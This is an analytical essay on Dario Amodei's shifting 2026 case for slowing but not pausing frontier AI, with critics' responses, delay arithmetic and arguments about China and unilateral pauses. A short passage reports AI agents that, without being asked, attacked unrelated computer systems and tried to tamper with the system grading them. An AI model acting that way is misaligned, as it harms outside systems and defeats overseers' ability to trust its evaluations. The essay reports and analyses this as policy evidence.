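In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) doubts that anyone can see far enough ahead for this. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, with no idea where the edge is. He first said Amodei wanted to slow to something like 50 km/h, when the driver needs to stop. After Amodei's November essay, he called that figure too generous and changed it to 85. The less the tests reveal, the more persuasive the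 comparison is. If they reveal danger even a few months ahead, developers who have slowed down have time to stop.

Other critics dispute who should bear the burden of proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. Anthropic's rule from March 2023 comes close to this, since it requires assuming that danger is possible until there is evidence against it. Amodei's later statements are less demanding. In November 2026 he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that promise, Anthropic continues until it decides for itself that the danger is real.

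Amodei's proposals for regulation would require more of developers. In his June essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before manufacturers can sell them, and wanted the government to be able to block the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. On the day the essay appeared, Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, objected in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that the restrictions had to apply to development, not deployment, and had to be global. The June essay does not answer the argument that a developer should have to show a model will be safe before training it. By the end of November, Amodei thought the government should also be able to block training and internal use, according to the passages that Eli Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.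 Even then, the government could block a training run only if the run presented an unacceptable risk.

### What Amodei accepted as evidence in 2026

Amodei changed his position in two steps during 2026, citing different evidence for each. In June he wrote that the risks were "clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose cyber abilities could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after. He therefore called for binding regulation, whereas Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required disclosure, such as California's SB 53. He did not yet ask for slower progress. He wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

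Three months later, Amodei called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this process, recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A large group of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. They also tried to tamper with the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argued that a more capable group with the same disregard for its instructions could have caused a catastrophe. He also said that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

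The Mythos Preview findings concern what a model can do, which the RSP was designed to measure, while the incident showed what agents did without being told to. The incident was a warning that did little harm, and a policy of waiting for evidence depends on getting such warnings before more harmful ones.

### Whether the warning leaves enough time

Waiting for evidence is safe only if a convincing warning comes early enough for people to respond before serious harm occurs. They would need time to persuade others that the warning is real, agree on what to do, and do it.

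In his September essay, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in the incident could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that an extra year or two before models reached "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment.

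These figures measure different things. The 6 to 12 months is a forecast of when one particular danger might arrive at the current pace. The year or two is additional time that he wants before a level of capability that he does not define, and he does not say that it is the level at which agents could take over the internet. It would be wrong to subtract one from the other and announce a shortfall. But if the two levels were the same, the figures would show how much developers would have to slow down, starting at once:

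| Time to the danger at the current pace | Extra time wanted | New time to the danger | Slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | threefold |
| 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | fivefold |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | twofold |
| 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | threefold |

A late start makes this harder. Suppose the critical level is six months away and developers take three months to agree. They then have to stretch the remaining three months of progress over 15 months to gain a year, a fivefold slowdown, or over 27 months to gain two years, a ninefold slowdown. The longer they take to agree, the closer an adequate slowdown comes to the halt that Amodei rejects. If the critical level is much further away, they can slow down less.

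Legislation is too slow for intervals like these. In June Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that recent policy moves were at least a year behind the technology. Companies can move faster if they have prepared, as Anthropic had when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

The voluntary steps that Amodei announced at the end of November gain little time by comparison. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported one of them, a delay in training. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, put the delay at six weeks and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continued during the delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training. Lifland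 estimated that if developers followed such a rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose, would delay it by about two months. These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, but even the longest is far short of a year.

Lifland also thinks that a year or two would not be enough, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The warnings of 2026 came late even if Amodei is right, though it may still be possible to act on them. If Lifland is right, they came much too late for an orderly response.

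The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Amodei was right that the models of 2023 and 2024 would not cause a catastrophe, and his forecasts of when serious danger would appear were fairly accurate. As he had expected, evidence of danger arrived before a disaster and made policymakers more willing to act. But the accuracy of his forecasts also helps his critics. He had told the Senate in 2023 to aim for working restrictions by 2025 or 2026, and in the middle of 2026 he was still asking for the first binding federal tests. A pause in 2023 might not have produced them, since governments could have wasted the time. Still, the case for waiting depended on people using the years before the danger arrived to prepare for it. Anthropic and others secured disclosure laws in those years, but when Amodei decided that AI had to slow down, no government had a tested way to slow it.

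## The claim that a pause could not work

Amodei's other main premise was that nobody could make a general pause hold. He put this most bluntly in the Cheeky Pint interview of August 2025, after John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, suggested that the big risk might be misregulating AI slightly and losing the growth it could bring. Amodei replied that he did not advocate stopping the technology. He said that geopolitical adversaries would go on building it, and that when he proposed even slight limits he had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against" him. He developed the argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable".

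### The grounds for calling it impossible

Amodei wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. If one company does not build it, he argued, others will do so "nearly as fast". This is a good reason to expect little from one company's pause, but it is weaker support for the claim that governments could not stop everyone, because the necessary chips are scarce. In the same essay, he called chips and the tools for making them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and wrote that China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. He wanted to use this bottleneck to hold China back, but governments could in principle also use it to enforce a pause.

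Better algorithms would gradually undermine such a limit. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. At that rate, reaching a given level of ability takes half as much computing power after one year and an eighth as much after three. Regulators who wanted to hold capabilities steady would have to keep lowering the permitted amount until the limit covered quite small data centres. This hardly affects a six-month pause but is a serious problem for an indefinite one, unless the pause also stops research on algorithms.

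Amodei next argued that rivals would continue developing AI. If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries, by which he mainly meant China, "would simply keep going", and he did not see how anyone could persuade them otherwise. He was predicting how China would respond to an offer to pause, and he cited no occasion on which it had refused one.

Opponents of a pause often ignore the possibility of offering China a joint pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, an opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead, even though the supporter repeatedly explains that China would be pausing too. The supporter accepts that China might refuse, or agree and then secretly cheat. Amodei did consider a pause that included China, but he dismissed it in one sentence.

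Cheating matters because neither country will hold back for long unless it can tell that the other is doing the same. Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that inspectors have some chance of finding them. Small experiments that improve algorithms are much easier to hide, and Lifland's low estimate of the gain from Anthropic's training delay suggests that these experiments may matter more than large runs. An agreement that covered only what inspectors could easily detect might therefore gain little time.

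Developers also have not settled what they would measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published the company's figures, but also saw drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make its models more capable at that stage without coming any closer to the limit.

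The last reason given for the claim is the money at stake. Amodei wrote in January that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip export controls and modest regulation. This is evidence that a pause would be politically difficult, but political resistance can weaken. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress, although White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were mixed. By the end of November, a White House accord had recommended outside evaluators inside AI companies, and there was a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei had said that money would block mild measures like these. But they do not restrict training, so they are little evidence of whether investors and politicians would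 accept a halt.

### What cannot be done and what should not be done

In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believed it was possible to build it safely. These are all reasons for not wanting a pause, and none of them shows that a pause is infeasible.

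His most serious objection is his fear of authoritarian states. In January he had described a government using superior AI to run armies of drones and watch its whole population, while countries without such systems stood as little chance as mice at war with humans. He also thought recursive self-improvement might let the leading country extend its lead. If so, a country that stopped for a year might never catch up. But this objection applies to a pause that China does not join. If China stopped at the same time, and other countries could confirm it, the pause would not put China ahead.

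The lost benefits would count even then. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Any delay, including the one he was proposing, would postpone benefits like these. Patients who wait an extra year for a treatment are just as badly off whether developers slowed down over several years or stopped for one. The benefits are a reason to keep any delay short, but they cannot explain why Amodei accepts a slowdown and rejects a pause of similar effect.

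### How his position moved during 2026

On 4 June Anthropic published the report *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the report as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) says Anthropic asked for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down. Amodei said in June that the world should at least attempt a pause if all parties, including rivals, took part and could verify it.

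In September he set out a plan for pacing, his term for slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping training. Amodei divided it into three steps, which countries and companies need not take in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.
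2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

Anthropic immediately committed to working with the evaluators and had begun doing so by November. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and it does partly address the problem of cheating. A company that has agreed to slow down can hardly hide a large project from inspectors who have the same access as employees. But the evaluators can only inspect companies that let them in, and a government that wanted to cheat would keep them out.

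The plan is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in January, when he ruled out both stopping and substantial slowing and saw a path only to "a slight moderation" in pace. Democracies would deny China chips for a few years and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. By September he wanted an extra year or two. The evidence that changed his mind was about how dangerous AI was, and it did not make the method for building AI more complicated or China easier to inspect. It could make politicians and rival executives more willing to act, and to some extent it did. He probably ruled out substantial slowing too firmly in January, but no government had yet tested how much slowing is possible.

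On Sunday 6 December Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he added that if a pause were truly global and verifiable and included China, "then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances of such a pause were "very low", particularly of keeping it in place for long, "but we should try".

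News reports accurately presented this as conditional support for a pause, but he had stated the same condition in June. If he would support a verified global pause, as the post says, he cannot think that every pause is undesirable, so "undesirable" in the November essay presumably referred to the kinds of pause he thought might actually happen. He had softened his view since January, when he did not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. He still expected an attempt to persuade them to fail, but he now thought it was worth making.

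He considered a global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own developers and hold China back through export controls, tighter security at AI companies and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). He also expected China to slow itself down a little, because its Communist Party would see AI as a political threat. He thought some narrow agreements were possible. Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that he believed a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

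### The size of Anthropic's own steps

Anthropic had already made some temporary changes to its pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The measures Amodei announced on 30 November were more specific. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. Lotz reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. The other measure was the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.

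StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei's defence of the six-week delay. He called it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table compares the delays, including the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to impose, with those leads, taking "a few months" to mean three.

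| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead over an American rival | Share of a 6-month lead over China | Share of a 12-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 60 days | 66% | 33% | 16% |
| 90 days | 99% | 49% | 25% |

These shares are the most of a lead that a single delay could use up, since Anthropic's researchers keep working throughout. During the 14 days, for example, they can still use the previous model. The figures support Amodei's view that one company would take a real risk by waiting 90 days while its American rivals did not, but they do not explain why he chose 14 days. A 28-day delay would use up at most about a third of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about 15 per cent of a six-month lead over China.

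Häggström was nearly speechless at how inadequate the 14 days were. He assumed, generously, that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before it lost the ability to stop them, and that no progress would happen during each wait. Even so, the world would gain only 84 days, and Lifland's model suggests a much shorter delay. Häggström also objected that Amodei would adopt the longer period only if his competitors had to do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay its destruction.

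Amodei had called the 14 days an experiment and "a first small step", and Lifland thought it useful as practice for longer periods. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Another commenter wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators inside the company could find out. Häggström is right that the steps gain little time, and they are better understood as a trial of whether a developer can keep such a rule.

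### Whether anyone should stop first

The year or two that Amodei wants is longer than most of the leads he describes. If American developers are 12 months ahead of China and take an extra 12 months to reach the critical level of capability, they arrive at the same time as their Chinese rivals. If they are six months ahead and take an extra 24, they tie only if something delays China by 18 months. Amodei relies on export controls and better security for most of this delay. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

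Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations for an international slowdown would follow. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland thinks an agreement is probably necessary, because the American lead is too short to allow the many years of slower development he wants.

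This plan would usefully test Amodei's forecast about China, but the talks would use up the lead. Negotiators would have 6 to 12 months to agree on limits and ways of checking them, and China could gain ground by prolonging the talks. Neither Amodei nor Lifland has direct evidence on whether a halt would make China more willing to sign or give it a reason to wait.

A similar dispute about companies began that autumn, after Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the advice that people at a company building dangerous AI should stop at once and tell the world why. But in a reply that Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander wrote that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the companies that cared most about safety.

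Critics focused on what he would do if both failed. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described this "plan C". Under it, the more careful companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of the others as possible, work on its safety, and release it only when a less careful rival was about to overtake them. Buterin thought this was in practice the same as an open race for dominance. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is nevertheless racing towards superintelligence, and that this leads other companies to race too.

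Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper on debate that Amodei co-wrote, argued that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposed that one frontier company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume training.

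A pause is easier to justify if the company can resume, as a rough calculation shows. Dearnaley offered an example in which things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if a careful company leads, and 60 per cent if another does. On those figures, the careful company seems to make things worse by stopping alone. But its pause might persuade the others to stop, and suppose that a pause by all of them would raise the chance to 95 per cent. If the careful company stops for good, the others must be at least 57 per cent likely to follow for the pause to be worthwhile. If it can resume, and a failed attempt loses only enough of its lead to reduce the chance from 80 to 78 per cent, that threshold falls to about 12 per cent. The 95 and 78 are invented for illustration, and a longer halt would lose more of the lead. Still, a conditional pause can be worth trying even when it will probably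 fail, which is close to what Amodei said in December about a global pause.

Irving doubts that a promise to pause is always easier to obtain from a company if it applies only when others pause too, though such a promise might seem to carry no risk. Before acting on it, managers would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Anthropic withdrew the RSP's broad promise to pause before it ever had to keep it, which gives his doubt some support.

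David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, makes the simpler objection that companies that want to slow down are already free to do so. That is true, and Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. Amodei would reply that a company acting alone falls behind those that continue, while companies acting together need the government's help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". This answers Sacks on an industry-wide slowdown, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not wait 28 days instead of 14.

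### An interested party

Dave Karpf (2026), who studies technology and politics, objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to Amodei having any role in setting the pace of AI development. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse and was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that it could compete for a $30 trillion market. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei had written in January that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. Karpf rejected the idea that AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable to build.

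Fudan University noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. The November essay appeared less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

Anthropic has conflicting interests in this debate. Because it sells AI, it benefits if people believe that nobody can stop AI development. If it is in the lead, it may also benefit from a slowdown that binds its rivals, provided that the rules preserve its position. Either interest could have shaped Amodei's argument, but that would not make the argument false. Alexander, who does not run an AI company, also rejects an unconditional unilateral halt.

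Amodei agrees with Karpf that companies should not have the final word. He wrote in January that the governance of AI companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny", and he now wants the government to have the power to block dangerous training runs. Outsiders can judge for themselves how scarce chips are and whether China is willing to negotiate, but they depend much more on Anthropic's word for why it delayed its next model and how much of its lead it lost as a result.
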